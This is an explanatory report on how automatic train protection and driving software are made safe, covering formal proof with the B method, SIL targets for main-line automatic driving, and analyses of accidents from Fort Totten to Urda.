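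The principle resembles an old bookkeeping check. A computer could store every value together with its remainder after division by a chosen number, say 97. The values 250 and 180 have remainders 56 and 83. Their sum, 430, should have the same remainder as 56 + 83 = 139, and both give 42. If a hardware fault turned 430 into 438, the remainder would be 50, which would reveal the error. About one random error in 97 would go undetected. A larger divisor makes that rarer, and Siemens uses one of around 10¹⁴.

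Dollé gives the full formula. The processor stores each variable X as a pair, the ordinary value X_F and a control value

X_C = −(2ᵏ · X_F mod A) + B_X + D.

The first term is the remainder check, with A as the divisor. B_X is a signature that depends on the variable and on the operations the program has performed on it, so a skipped or repeated step changes it. D changes with every calculation cycle, which exposes a value left over from the previous cycle. Before the software enters service, an analysis tool computes the expected signatures from the source code. At the end of each cycle, a separate fail-safe device compares the actual signatures with the expected ones and forces every output to its restrictive state if they differ. The chance that the device accepts a wrong value is around 10⁻¹⁴.

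This scheme doesn't depend on the processor being reliable. Siemens could use an ordinary Pentium and an uncertified commercial compiler (the program that translates source code into machine instructions), because an error in either would corrupt the signatures. The scheme does depend on the compiler and the analysis tool not sharing a mistake, which Siemens defends by pointing out that different people built them for different purposes. More importantly, a coded processor only guarantees that the computer carries out the program as written, so the signatures will still be correct if the program releases the brakes at the wrong moment.

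### Proving the program

RATP, the Paris transport operator, learned this from the same RER project. Its system, SACEM, passed its planned tests, but trials on the track then revealed unsafe behaviour. Bonvoisin (2016) recounts in *25 Years of Formal Methods at RATP* that a few software experts then tried to prove the program correct, largely by hand, and found safety bugs the tests had missed. Dollé reports about twenty design errors and says the exercise was very expensive.

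For its next big project, the driverless line 14, RATP wanted the software delivered with its proof. It funded an industrial toolkit for the B method, devised by Jean-Raymond Abrial, one of the SACEM experts, and required its supplier to develop the line's ATP with it. Engineers first write the requirements as a mathematical model. They then replace the model's abstract ideas, step by step, with things a computer can handle, such as whole numbers and comparisons. At each step, the tool generates the statements that must be true for the new version to keep the properties of the old one, and the engineers must prove them all.

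Dollé gives a small example in which a train in a forbidden zone must trigger its emergency brake. The abstract model treats the train and the zone as sets of positions, and the brake is on exactly when the sets overlap. In the program, the train covers positions *a* to *b*, the zone covers *c* to *d*, and a chain of seven comparisons decides whether to brake. This gives eight statements to prove, one for each comparison and one for the case where none applies.

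The second comparison leaves the brake off if *b* ≤ *c*, and Dollé leaves the proof of that branch to the reader as an exercise. The proof fails when *b* = *c*, because the end of the train is then on the first position of the zone, so the sets overlap and the brake should be on. The condition should be *b* < *c*. Dollé may have planted the mistake, or it may be a misprint. Either way, it shows the value of the method, because a tester would notice the mistake only by trying the exact case *b* = *c*, whereas nobody can finish the proof without finding it.

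Real programs have many thousands of such statements. *Applying a Formal Method in Industry* (Lecomte, Deharbe and colleagues, 2020) reports that line 14's software has 110,000 lines of B, from which the tools produced 86,000 lines of Ada code. It also describes a typical ATP of about 100,000 lines of B, whose proof consists of 23,000 statements. The tool proves 83% of these automatically, and engineers have to guide it through the rest. The Siemens system that New York deployed on its existing Canarsie line in 2006 was larger, with almost 270,000 lines of B and more than 80,000 statements.

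Siemens then dropped unit tests, which would only repeat what the proof covers. It kept the tests of the whole software's behavior, which its testers write from the plain-language specification and never from the mathematical one, because a mistake in translating the requirements into mathematics would otherwise pass both the proof and the tests. Two independent tools translate the finished B program into Ada, and the coded processor checks that the train's computer executes it correctly.

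Lecomte and colleagues report that nobody has found a bug in line 14's proved software since the proof was complete, in the later tests or in service, which began in October 1998. Bonvoisin wrote in 2016 that the software had never needed to be modified. Siemens has adapted it for many other lines, including Paris line 4, as Leuschel notes in *Programming in B* (2024), and around 100 lines use an Alstom system that also relies on B.

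These reports come from RATP, its supplier and the company that sells the toolkit, so none is neutral. A clean record also can't establish a failure rate near the SIL 4 target. Even if line 14 had run fifty trains for 18 hours a day since it opened, they would have run for only about nine million hours in total, far fewer than the three billion needed.

RATP's experience with other suppliers' software is more convincing, because it compares proof with testing on the same programs. European procurement rules prevented RATP from insisting on B, and EN 50128, the software standard at the time, highly recommended formal methods at SIL 3 and SIL 4 but also accepted development based on tests. So in 2010 RATP itself began proving properties of finished software, using PERF, a method that doesn't depend on how the supplier wrote the program. Bonvoisin reports that every time RATP has used PERF,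 it has revealed unsafe bugs in software that had already passed through the supplier's validation, early enough for RATP to fix them before the trains entered service. Replacing validation tests with proof also cut the total validation work by about a quarter. Bonvoisin doesn't say how many bugs there were or how serious they were, but even one per project would suggest that thorough testing regularly misses dangerous bugs.

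### What a proof takes for granted

A proof shows that the program never breaks certain rules if certain assumptions are true. On a metro, much of the remaining safety work is showing that those assumptions are true, and accidents have happened where they were false.

**Sensors and hardware.** *Formal Methods in Safety Critical Railway Systems* (2023), which discusses controllers for platform doors, says that proof guarantees correct behaviour "in absence of failure of its components". A proved ATP that receives a speed of 40 km/h will act correctly for 40 km/h, even if the train is travelling at 60. Lecomte and colleagues say that software can't be SIL 4 by itself, however it is written, because the hardware can fail too. Timing also depends on hardware. According to Dollé, the B language can't express real-time limits directly, so the proof assumes that the computer runs the program at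 regular intervals.

ERA warns against confusing two numbers that can both be 10⁻⁹. One is the tolerable rate, per hour, at which the train protection equipment fails to command the brakes when it should. The other is the chance that the brakes, once commanded, slow the train less than the calculation assumes, and improving the software doesn't reduce that chance.

**Track data.** The same ATP or interlocking program runs on many lines, with data that describe each line's track. If the data list a downhill gradient as flat, the program will calculate too short a braking distance, even if its code is correct. Busard and colleagues put deliberate errors into a model of the data for Namêche station. In the model, a single wrong lock let points move under a train, and a missing lock let two trains collide. Their tool found both errors.

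Railways now automate much of this checking. Lecomte and colleagues say that engineers used to spend more than six months checking 100,000 items of data against 1,000 rules by hand, and that a computer does it in minutes once somebody has formalised the rules. *Industrial-Strength Verification of Solid State Interlocking Programs* (Iliasov, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) reports automated proofs for 26 real main-line interlockings, as a supplement to manual checks. But data can satisfy every rule and still describe the track wrongly, so somebody has to compare the data with the actual railway, and do it again after engineers move a signal.

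Proving that a program meets its specification can't show that the specification is right. If nobody thought to require that points stay locked under a train, a program that moves them could still be proved correct. Writing the specification in mathematics exposes vague wording, but it doesn't reveal hazards that nobody considered.

A subtler problem is that a proof of the form "if the surroundings behave as assumed, the train is safe" remains valid when the surroundings don't behave as assumed, but then it promises nothing. *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic* (2022) points out that a faulty controller can pass by making the assumption false. For example, if the engineers assume that the wheels never slide, but the controller brakes so hard that they do, the proof remains valid even though the train overruns.

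Line 14's proof covered the ATP software, but a metro's safety also depends on its trains, trackside equipment, data and operating procedures. Engineers have since tried to prove the safety of the whole system. Lecomte's company, ClearSy, did so for a New York subway line in 2012, using a set of models that were each a page or two long. RATP started a similar project in 2016. At the time, Bonvoisin considered safety-critical software almost mastered but the system level far from it. By 2020, the approach was in use on all the new automatic lines in Paris, according to Lecomte and colleagues.

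### Why the problem is small enough to prove

The few data that the protection layer needs are also simple. Lecomte and colleagues list whole numbers for the braking calculation, true-or-false values for the interlocking and tables of whole numbers for the track. The interlocking at Namêche is small enough for a computer to search all of its reachable states. If each of the 14 routes, seven sets of points and seven track circuits had only two possible states, there would be 2²⁸, or about 268 million, combinations. That is too many to test by hand, but the software that Busard and colleagues used checked their 132 basic safety rules in under fifteen minutes. Bigger stations are harder to check, because each additional component multiplies the number of combinations.

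The physics is simple too. A train moves along a line, so its position is one number, and its stopping distance follows from basic mechanics. Engineers account for complications such as friction on wet steel with a single pessimistic deceleration, which they can measure for a particular train without an accurate model of how it arises.

Having one safe action helps even more. If braking is always acceptable, engineers can resolve every doubt in favour of braking. They can round the speed up, the braking rate down and the position forwards, and treat an uncertain track section as occupied. These choices may stop a train unnecessarily, but they don't make a collision more likely. The specification can then be a plain rule about when to brake, with no need to weigh one danger against another. This doesn't work for hazards that braking doesn't remove, such as a fire in a tunnel.

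Nobody has to prove anything about how the driving software (ATO) chooses a speed, because the braking calculation already assumes it will choose the worst one. The ATO contributes to the 316 m only through 1.5 seconds of acceleration at 1 m/s², and the motors, not the software that commands them, must limit that acceleration.

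## What harm can the driving software still do when the protection works?

The ATP stops a train that goes too fast or too far, whatever the ATO commands. But the ATO also works the doors, holds the train still at platforms and decides how hard to pull away. A mistake in any of these can kill people even if the train never exceeds its speed limit. The claim that the ATO needs no safety integrity because the ATP catches its errors is therefore wrong, unless other equipment covers the doors, the traction and the brakes at standstill. Engineers who checked the claim for driverless main-line trains found that half of the driving functions needed a SIL.

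In the ERTMS Users Group's *ERTMS/ATO Operational Requirements* (2023), European railways state that ATO "is not a safety critical system" at any grade from GoA1 to GoA4. They assign any safety function that automatic driving needs to other systems, such as ETCS, the main-line ATP. This is a rule for allocating safety functions, so ATO is harmless only if those functions have actually been built into the other systems. That work is unfinished for GoA3 and GoA4, and the group includes the requirements for those grades for information only.

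*Railroads as Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) gives the usual description, in which automatic train operation (ATO) drives "within the ATP envelope". This envelope, set by automatic train protection (ATP), limits speed and movement authority but does not cover the doors.

### What the driver was catching

At GoA2, a driver in the cab covers many of the gaps. Under ERA's *ERTMS/ATO System Requirements Specification* (2023), only the driver can engage automatic driving. The driver must first check that it is safe to start, for example that passengers have finished boarding. The driver's door commands override the software's. If the software stops the train in the wrong place, automatic driving disengages and the driver lines it up by hand.

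The driver is therefore a barrier, which allows a less strict safety requirement for the driving software. If a driver corrects 99 of every 100 dangerous door commands, the software must issue them 100 times less often once the driver is removed to keep the risk the same.

DB Cargo's *Shift2Rail IP 5 ARCC Demonstrator data* reports that during freight tests of ATO with ETCS, weaknesses in the automatic control of the train raised safety concerns and led test drivers to intervene. DB Cargo concluded that engineers still had to settle which system was responsible for each part of controlling the train.

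### Failing every output on paper

R2DATO, an EU research project, is designing automatic driving up to GoA4 for main lines. Its designers wanted to reuse the GoA2 driving software, so they assumed that all its functions could stay at Basic Integrity. Foreste and colleagues tested that assumption in a safety analysis dated December 2025 and published in April 2026. The team came from suppliers such as Hitachi, Siemens and Alstom, and from the Swiss, German and French railways.

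The design has a driving module, which performs the functions of the ATO, and a processing module, which responds to incidents in place of the driver and attendant. A third module, the repository, collects journey and track data and shares them with the other two. Separate teams are analysing the perception system and remote driving.

Foreste and colleagues examined what happens when a function's output is wrong. The consequences are the same however the software produced that output, so a learned controller that took over one of these functions in the same train would have to meet the same target.

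The team considered what would happen if each output of each function appeared when it shouldn't, failed to appear, came early, came late or had the wrong value. They traced the effect of each fault from the function to its module, then to the train and the railway, and finally to a type of accident. For example, one entry covers a request for too much traction.

The starting target depends on the severity of the accident. The team used the EU's targets of 10⁻⁹ per hour for catastrophic accidents and 10⁻⁷ per hour for critical ones, and added targets of 10⁻⁶ per hour for accidents that injure people without killing anyone and 10⁻⁵ per hour for possible minor injuries.

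The team then loosened the target wherever independent barriers reduced the risk. How much a human barrier counted depended on the task, the working conditions and stress. The team also counted physical conditions. For instance, a train whose holding brake is off during boarding rolls away only if the track slopes. If one platform in ten were steep enough, a starting target of 10⁻⁷ would loosen to 10⁻⁶.

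A bottom-up analysis of individual functions can miss hazards that come from how people operate the railway, so the team also wants a top-down analysis. *Towards applying STPA to autonomous railway systems* (Tonk, Boussif and El-Koursi, 2025) took a step towards this for GoA2 by mapping the hierarchy of controls that keeps such trains safe. Braband's *Approach for a Risk Analysis for Automated Train Operation* describes a German project on acceptable risk at GoA3 and GoA4, but the project's contract excludes safety targets for technical components. The R2DATO figures are therefore unusually useful to anyone building a driving module.

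### Half of the functions need a SIL

The common claim held for speed and distance. Foreste and colleagues concluded that ETCS completely and independently controls overspeed and overrunning the movement authority, provided its input data are correct. The claim held less well for the rest of the driving module. The table gives the team's final targets and the grade each implies.

| Function of the driving module | Tolerable dangerous failures per hour | Grade |
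|---|---|---|
| Start opening the doors | 10⁻⁹ | SIL 4 |
| Regulate traction and braking | 10⁻⁷ | SIL 2 |
| Request the holding brake | 10⁻⁷ | SIL 2 |
| Determine the module's own state, such as whether it is engaged | 10⁻⁷ | SIL 2 |
| Check the conditions for departure | 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ | SIL 2 |
| Compute speed and acceleration | 10⁻⁶ | SIL 1 |
| Keep to the timetable and save energy | 10⁻⁶ | SIL 1 |
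| Manage slippery rails | 10⁻⁵ | Basic Integrity |
| Supervise the service brake | 10⁻⁵ | Basic Integrity |
| Stop exactly at the intended place | More than 10⁻⁴ | Basic Integrity |
| Control the initial traction | More than 10⁻⁴ | Basic Integrity |
| Acquire data about the train | More than 10⁻⁴ | Basic Integrity |
| Determine the maximum authorised speed | No safety impact | None |
| Detect the final stopping point | No safety impact | None |

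The SIL 1 results for saving energy and choosing a speed look odd, because the ATP's overspeed protection backs up both functions. The results matter for learned control because a learned controller would have the most to offer in these two functions. Regulating traction and braking, which turns the chosen speed into commands, is SIL 2.

The door target equals the starting target for a catastrophic accident, so it includes no credit for the existing barriers. This is probably because none of them checks that there is a platform outside. The train's own control system prevents the doors from opening while the train is running and releases them only below 3 km/h, so a train could stop on a viaduct and open its doors with every existing barrier working.

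Jovicic's guide to the EU targets treats a door that opens by mistake as a critical failure, with a target of 10⁻⁷. A stricter target makes sense if the driving module's command opens every door on one side of a full train.

The team proposes that the ATP should check the train's alignment with the platform before the doors open. Metro ATP already does this, allowing the doors to open only once the train has stopped in the right place. Metro ATO can have a low grade partly because the ATP does more than limit speed.

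The safety target for accurate stopping is far looser than the one for door opening, because stopping 20 m short is mostly a nuisance if the doors stay shut. But the system that keeps them shut must locate the train independently of the driving module. If it relies on the driving module's position estimate, one error will both stop the train in the wrong place and open the doors there.

**Brakes at standstill.** If the driving module doesn't request the holding brake, the train may roll while people are boarding. Overspeed protection doesn't help, because a train that starts moving at a platform is still well below any speed limit. If the module keeps the brake on while the motors pull, the brake may overheat, which can cause a fire or weaken later braking. Other existing equipment prevents much of this harm. It applies the holding brake automatically at standstill, stops the train if it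 rolls away, and limits how long the motors can pull against the brake, for example to 85 seconds on passenger trains.

Too much traction can pull a long train apart, again without breaking a speed limit. The safety team proposed that the train's control system should monitor traction and intervene. The designers answered that the ATP can already cut traction, and that the driving software (ATO) can take the freight into account because it receives load information. The safety team asked which system would detect the excessive traction and tell the ATP to cut it. They also pointed out that giving the ATO information does not protect against a failure of the ATO. Better information may reduce a controller's mistakes, but another system still has to catch those that remain.

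### Data that pass through the driving software

The ATP's protection depends on correct input data, which are harder to ensure without a driver. For example, ETCS will intervene too late if its data overstate how well the train brakes.

At GoA3 and GoA4, the ERTMS Users Group requires trackside ATO equipment to be able to send train data to ETCS through the onboard ATO. Software with no official safety role may therefore carry data that the protection layer depends on. Foreste and colleagues suggest that the ATP could check this data against another source and intervene if the two disagree. Until somebody builds that check, the ATP isn't fully independent of the ATO, even if they run on separate computers.

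Track data raise a similar problem. Two of the repository's functions, acquiring the track data and matching them to the route, have targets of 10⁻⁹. Every module on the train uses these data, so a platform recorded in the wrong place could cause errors in both the driving module and any module that checks it.

### When the train has to keep moving

The protection layer can't make a train move. If a burning train is in a tunnel and the driving module stops supplying traction, the passengers are stuck in the tunnel with the fire.

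European rules set requirements for a passenger train's ability to keep running during a fire. That ability depends on the driving module's traction commands, but the designers want the module to stay at Basic Integrity. Foreste and colleagues leave open whether the driving module should become safety-relevant after all, or whether the processing module should take over traction when it detects a fire. Either way, some driving software would need a safety integrity level (SIL).

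The passenger alarm has the same difficulty. On a conventional train it alerts the driver, and the train brakes if the driver doesn't respond within ten seconds. The driver can override the brake to get out of a tunnel. On an unattended train the alarm may go to the control centre, which may not have contact with the train everywhere on the line. Braking automatically when nobody answers could then stop a burning train in a tunnel.

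The team lists fifteen barriers against fire. Eight already exist, including fire-resistant materials and rescue points. The other seven are proposals or need further discussion, such as stopping the train automatically at a safe place, halting trains in the opposite direction, and telling passengers which way to walk so that they don't follow the smoke.

With barriers of this kind, the function that monitors the fire alarm is rated at Basic Integrity. This rating seems optimistic, because one proposed barrier relies on passengers to notice the fire and raise the alarm. The team says this must count as an "intuitive task with clear rules and good training". Passengers have no training, so the team also proposes safety information like that on aircraft.

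### Getting back to Basic Integrity

The team could not confirm that Basic Integrity was enough for the driving module, but it offered the designers three ways to justify that level. They can document existing barriers that the analysis missed, add independent barriers elsewhere on the train, or have the processing module supervise the driving module's dangerous outputs.

Any of these would have to work very well for the doors, which need a credit of 10,000 even after the team allows for causes shared by the barrier and the driving module. Traction and the holding brake need a further credit of 100, which is more realistic.

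Supervision suits the doors because the rule for opening them is short. The train must be stationary and in the right place, with a platform on the side where the doors will open. The processing module is a plausible supervisor, since three of its other functions already have targets of 10⁻⁹. But it gets its track data from the same repository as the driving module, so the repository has to be as trustworthy as the check. Excessive traction is harder to supervise because the limit depends on the train's load, where its locomotives are and whether it is pushing through a curve.

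The targets are provisional. Foreste and colleagues count existing and proposed barriers as mitigation, so a target that relies on a proposed barrier will tighten if the designers can't build it. They analysed version 1.0.0 of the specification, but Europe's Rail's *Testing scenarios and Regional line demonstrations planning* (2026) names version 1.1.0 as the basis for the project's demonstrators. The analysis also excludes cyberattacks.

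An earlier project had already identified some of the problems in the driving module when the specification was at version 0.3.0. Its safety engineers gave the designers a list of hazards and had little further contact with them, and several of the problems were still in version 1.0.0.

### Why metros didn't count as a precedent

Foreste and colleagues could have avoided much of this work by accepting unattended metros as a reference system. They took ideas from metro safety analyses, but judged metros too different in use and environment to settle any of the hazards by comparison.

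The details of their analysis support this decision. A main-line tunnel may be far from the next station, and the train may be out of contact with the control centre. Main lines also carry freight trains, which metros don't, and have level crossings. The ERTMS Users Group requires automatic driving to disengage when an unprotected crossing is "announced to the driver", and applies this even to GoA4, where there is no driver. The team borrowed one safeguard from metros, a speed limit while trains couple, but still had to ask whether main-line trains had it and which system would enforce it.

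The team had reason to be strict. A metro and a main-line train both run on rails, with similar brakes and the same kind of protection, but those similarities mostly concern speed and distance, which ETCS already covers. The remaining hazards depend on platforms, tunnels, couplings and people, where the two railways differ most.

If metro experience can't settle these hazards for another train, it can't settle them for a power grid or a waterworks, but engineers there can still use the method. They would have to suppose, on paper, that each output of their controller fails, including outputs that no existing protection device monitors, and work out which failures can hurt someone while every protected quantity stays within its limits.

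## How have automatic protection systems failed in service?

Automatic protection has failed in service when an assumption its designers relied on stopped being true. The five accidents in the table show four ways this can happen. Only the Yokohama train was unattended. The others had drivers, but the first three depended on the same kinds of protection that unattended metros use, and the Urda accident happened after that protection had stopped the traffic.

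| Accident | Cause | Casualties | What safety relied on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort Totten, Washington, June 2009 | Sensing | 9 dead, about 50 taken to hospital | Track circuits detect every train |
| Seaside Line, Yokohama, June 2019 | Specification | More than a dozen injured | The motors turn in the commanded direction |
| Joo Koon, Singapore, November 2017 | Change of configuration | 38 injured | The signalling has the right length for the train ahead |
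| Tsuen Wan line, Hong Kong, March 2019 | Change of configuration | 2 drivers taken to hospital | The standby computer has the same data as the main one |
| Urda, Spain, October 2026 | Operation after the protection stopped traffic (provisional) | At least 69 dead, more than 200 injured | People can keep trains apart without the equipment |

Investigators did not blame the driving software (ATO) for any of the first four, and at Urda people were driving.

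### A train the track circuit missed

On 22 June 2009, a Red Line train in Washington stopped short of Fort Totten station to wait for the platform to clear. The train behind it was running under automatic train operation, and the automatic train protection system kept sending it speed commands as though the track ahead were empty. Its driver saw the stopped train and applied the emergency brake, but too late to prevent a collision.

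A track circuit should show "occupied" whenever it has a fault. In Washington, a transmitter sent a signal through the rails to a receiver, and a train's wheels were supposed to cut it off. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that a transmitter had developed a stray oscillation, which reached the receiver through the equipment racks instead of the rails, so the receiver had a signal whether or not a train was there. The designers had made the circuit fail safely if the signal was lost, but had not protected it against a signal arriving by another path.

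Maintenance crews had replaced a component of this circuit five days earlier, and the circuit had failed to detect trains since then. Most of those trains rolled through the section and were detected again by the next circuit. The train that was hit had been moving slowly enough to stop entirely inside the section.

The ATO had no information of its own about the train ahead. It drove wherever the ATP permitted, so a false "clear" from one track circuit was enough to cause a collision unless the driver saw the train ahead and braked in time.

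Metro had already had a warning in 2005, when another track circuit, near Rosslyn station, failed to detect a train and drivers stopped just in time. Engineers then developed a better test for track circuits, but Metro never made it routine. The NTSB cited Metro's failure to use the test routinely, along with the faulty circuit, in the probable cause. It also urged Metro to monitor continuously for trains that disappear from detection, which is feasible because a train can't physically vanish between one section and the next.

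Metro replaced the suspect type of equipment and switched off ATO across the network. In Fortune's *'The transit world is where innovation goes to die'* (2026), Metro's head, Randy Clarke, points out that the fault had nothing to do with automatic driving. ATO returned to the Red Line in 2024 and to Metro's other lines in 2025. Driving by hand in the meantime may have kept drivers more alert, but they still relied on track circuits to show where other trains were.

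### A train that set off backwards

Yokohama's Seaside Line is a small railway whose rubber-tyred trains run unattended. On 1 June 2019, a train that should have reversed direction and left the Shin-Sugita terminus set off the wrong way and hit the buffer stop about 25 metres away.

The Japan Transport Safety Board traced this to a wire that carried the direction command to the motor controllers. The wire had rubbed against the metal car body until it failed. The controllers were designed to keep the last direction they had been given if they received no command. That would have been correct at most stations, where the train continues in the same direction, but at a terminus the train has to reverse. The train's automatic equipment had registered the change of direction, but nothing checked that the motors had followed it.

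The broken wire was a random failure, but the more serious failure was systematic, because the specification allowed a train to move without a valid direction command. A speed limit couldn't have prevented the accident, since the train was moving at a normal speed for leaving a station.

The analysis of driving functions by Foreste and colleagues is meant to find this sort of error. An engineer who asked what happens if the direction command fails to appear would have had to trace the effect to the motors, and would have found that the train could hit the buffer stop. The safe response was also easy to specify, because a train standing at a platform can stay there.

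The operator put drivers on the trains for about three months. Engineers changed the design so that a train without a direction command could not start, and the line returned to unattended operation at the end of August.

### Accidents while the signalling was changing

In 2017, Singapore was replacing the signalling on its East West Line. The extension to Tuas already used the new system, while the older part of the line still used the old one. Trains switched between the two systems at Joo Koon station.

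The supplier, Thales, had added a protective software feature to deal with incompatibilities between the two. On 15 November, a train lost this feature when it passed a faulty signalling circuit. The new system then recorded the train as having three cars when it had six. Each car is roughly 23 m long, so the system marked nearly 70 m of occupied track as free.

A train stopped about ten metres behind another at Joo Koon. A minute later the second train moved off automatically. Its driver applied the emergency brake, but the trains collided at about 16 km/h.

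Both the old and new signalling systems worked on the track they were designed for. The danger came from temporarily combining them, which depended on a workaround that a single trackside fault could remove. In response, the authorities separated the systems by stopping trains between Joo Koon and the next station, Gul Circle, and running buses between the two until the whole line moved to the new signalling in May 2018. This inconvenienced passengers, but it eliminated the interface, so the workaround no longer had to be shown to be reliable.

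Hong Kong's accident happened at about 2:45 a.m. on 18 March 2019, while engineers were testing new signalling on the Tsuen Wan line with no passengers on board. Two trains entered the crossover near Central station from different tracks, and one hit the side of the other.

The new system had a main computer, a standby ready to take over immediately, and a third computer in case both failed. The third was meant to avoid common cause failures, so it did not copy everything from the other two. According to Hong Kong's Electrical and Mechanical Services Department, a programming error during a software change prevented the third computer from recreating the data for the conflict zone at the crossover. Without that data, it could not stop two trains from using the crossover at once when it took over.

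The operator, MTR, had added the third computer to keep trains running, and the risk assessment had not fully addressed how this might affect safety. The department also criticised the supplier's simulations for not covering the changeover well enough. MTR suspended the tests, and the supplier had to correct the software and test it more thoroughly before they could resume.

Two-out-of-three voting would not have helped in this state, because the computers were not sharing the decision. A standby computer, like the hot box detector in Jovicic's example, can go for years without being needed, and a mistake in it can stay hidden for as long. Engineers therefore have to test the changeover and its data as well as each computer. On the Tsuen Wan line, the software failed to protect people, but testing at night kept the casualties to two drivers.

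Both accidents involved changes by the supplier to safety-critical software or data, which is also the main difficulty with retraining a learned controller.

### Restarting after a safe stop

At Urda, the protection equipment failed safely. The Madrid–Seville high-speed line uses an ATP system called LZB, which monitors trains continuously and can brake them. González (2026) reports in *Double failure revealed in Toledo train disaster* that trains halted when LZB failed on the morning of 28 October 2026, and that staff then authorised them to continue under the fallback signalling. The accident happened after the trains restarted.

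Spain's accident investigation authority, AITAT, published its first note the day after the collision. *AITAT details Urda accident in first report* (Bustos, 2026) gives the note's chronology. LZB failed at 08:31. Trains then ran under lineside signals, while drivers and the control centre at Madrid's Atocha station exchanged instructions in formal messages called *telefonemas*. At 08:53 an AVE, a high-speed train run by the state operator Renfe, hit the back of a train run by its competitor Iryo that was standing at the entry signal for Urda station. The AVE was carrying 386 people and the Iryo train 152. AITAT's preliminary estimate of the impact speed is 160 to 200 km/h.

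AITAT described a chain of failures, instructions and actions, and said that the barriers needed to prevent or limit the accident had not operated, but it drew no definitive conclusions about why. A month later, *Un mes de la tragedia de Urda* (Bustos, 2026) reported that 69 people had died, about twenty were still in hospital, and AITAT had not ruled out any hypothesis. The final report should take about a year.

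In Bustos's account, the leading but still preliminary explanation is that both trains had stopped in the same block section, the stretch of track between two lineside signals. A signal controls entry to a section, so it can't separate two trains already inside it. If this is what happened, the AVE had no red signal between it and the Iryo when it set off again. The rules for that situation require the driver to run on sight, slowly enough to stop short of any obstacle.

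Nobody has yet established why the AVE was going so fast. Renfe says its driver followed the instructions received, but Renfe is not a neutral source, because its account directs attention to the control centre, which belongs to the infrastructure company Adif. *Urda rail investigation reveals third train continued on opposite track* (Sáiz-Pardo, 2026) reports that another driver refused an incorrect instruction to run at normal speed. *La caja negra del Iryo* (laSexta, 2026) reports recorder data, first published by *El Mundo*, in which the driver of the stationary Iryo tried three or four times to reach the control centre and got no answer. If both reports are right, the fallback depended on drivers correcting the control centre's instructions and on the control centre answering calls, which it failed to do.

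In its newest report, from early November, AITAT recommends running on sight until the railway has revised its procedures, according to RTVE's *El organismo independiente que investiga el accidente de tren en Urda recomienda* (2026). AITAT can recommend this provisional safety measure without having settled the cause. For this line, Renfe had already adopted a protocol that would have prevented the collision, according to El Español's *Renfe refuerza la seguridad en el AVE Madrid-Sevilla con un protocolo* (2026). The investigators want trains that restart without LZB to run at 40 km/h, according to press reports collected in Crónica Central's *La investigación del accidente de Urda recomienda implantar la marcha*.

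A limit of 40 km/h would greatly shorten stopping distances. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and braking at 1 m/s², a train stops from 40 km/h in about 80 m. From 160 km/h it needs more than a kilometre, which is usually further than a driver can see an obstacle clearly. But the limit would also cause long delays. Euronews' *El primer informe técnico de Urda apunta a una "cadena" de fallos* (2026) gives the length of unprotected track as 63 km, which would take a train 95 minutes at 40 km/h, compared with 19 minutes at 200 km/h. With trains queuing behind it, the control centre has a strong incentive to return to normal speed as early as the rules permit.

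In early November the government also approved a safety plan that includes a digital model of the network, cross-validation, and better working conditions for traffic staff (Bustos, 2026, *El Gobierno aprueba un plan para reforzar la seguridad*). By 2 December the line still had no reopening date. AITAT had not finished staffing its railway branch and was using air and maritime specialists at Urda (El Español, 2026, *La AITAT despliega a técnicos aéreos y marítimos en Urda*).

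Spanish authorities knew about this kind of risk before the accident. In 2024, AITAT's predecessor investigated a similar incident, warned that checks by traffic staff could fail, and asked for technical safeguards, according to El Español's *La CIAF exigió en 2024 reforzar el sistema y los protocolos* (2026). After an accident at Adamuz, on the same corridor, the rail safety agency issued a further warning, advising running on sight in emergencies and making sure that block sections were clear, according to El Español's *La Agencia de Seguridad Ferroviaria alertó de fallos de comunicación* (2026).

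### How much risk the fallback adds

Railways call running without the normal equipment degraded mode. It is rare, but people are far less reliable than SIL 4 equipment, so it can still account for much of the risk. Suppose that the protection is out of service for one hour in 10,000 and that staff running trains without it cause a fatal accident once in 100,000 hours of such running. The resulting rate is

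10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁹ per hour.

That already equals the EU's design target for a function whose failure is catastrophic, even if the ATP itself never fails dangerously. One fatal mistake in 100,000 hours is also a demanding standard for staff who run trains by telephone, under pressure and with little practice, because it allows only one such mistake in more than eleven years of continuous running.

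A safety case therefore has to cover not only how the train stops but also who may restart it, how they know that the track is clear, and what limits the speed if they are wrong. The speed limit is the easiest of these to automate. A train that physically can't exceed 40 km/h without its ATP would protect passengers from a bad instruction, whereas a rule in a manual relies on the people who might make the mistake.

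When automatic control fails on an unattended metro train, there is no driver on board to receive a message or look out of the window, so staff may have to reach the train and drive it slowly from an emergency control panel. Kuala Lumpur's Kelana Jaya line had run without drivers since 1998. In May 2021, a driver was manually controlling an empty train on the line because its onboard computers had failed. The driver took it in the wrong direction, and it collided with an automatic train full of passengers. The accident was the line's worst and injured more than 200 people, dozens of them seriously.

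### The record of unattended metros

No passenger appears to have died in a collision between trains on an unattended metro since the first lines opened in the early 1980s, but there have been other serious accidents. In 1993, a train on Osaka's unattended New Tram failed to brake at a terminus and hit the buffer stop, injuring around 200 people. In January 2022, a passenger died after becoming trapped at the platform doors on Shanghai's Line 15. That death involved no speeding or conflicting routes, and it supports Foreste and colleagues' concern about the functions that the ATP's speed limit doesn't cover.

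A record without fatal collisions is stronger evidence of safety the longer the trains have run. According to figures from UITP and the Chinese metro association, unattended lines grew from about 1,300 km at the end of 2020 to roughly 3,300 km in mid-2026. Adding up the length in service each year gives about 12,000 kilometre-years. If there was one train per kilometre of line, running 18 hours a day, the trains ran for about 80 million hours.

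With no fatal collisions in 80 million hours, engineers can be 95% confident that the true rate is below

3 / 80,000,000 ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁸ per train-hour.

This is an excellent record, but the limit is still nearly forty times the 10⁻⁹ target. Including the years before 2020 might double the hours, but that would not change the conclusion. The trains also run many different systems and software versions, so the hours are even weaker evidence about any one of them.

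It is hard to compare the safety of unattended metros with that of metros that have drivers, because they differ in more than automation. Many metro deaths involve people on the track, and unattended lines usually have platform doors that keep people off the track. Those doors would also make a line with drivers safer. Unattended lines also tend to be newer, with newer trains and signalling. A good comparison would follow the same line before and after its conversion to unattended operation, and separate the effect of the doors from that of the automation.

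The accidents in this section were chosen to illustrate different causes, so they can't be used to estimate how common each cause is. Still, two of the five happened while engineers were changing the signalling. Such changes take up only a few years in the life of a line, which justifies extra caution while they are under way.

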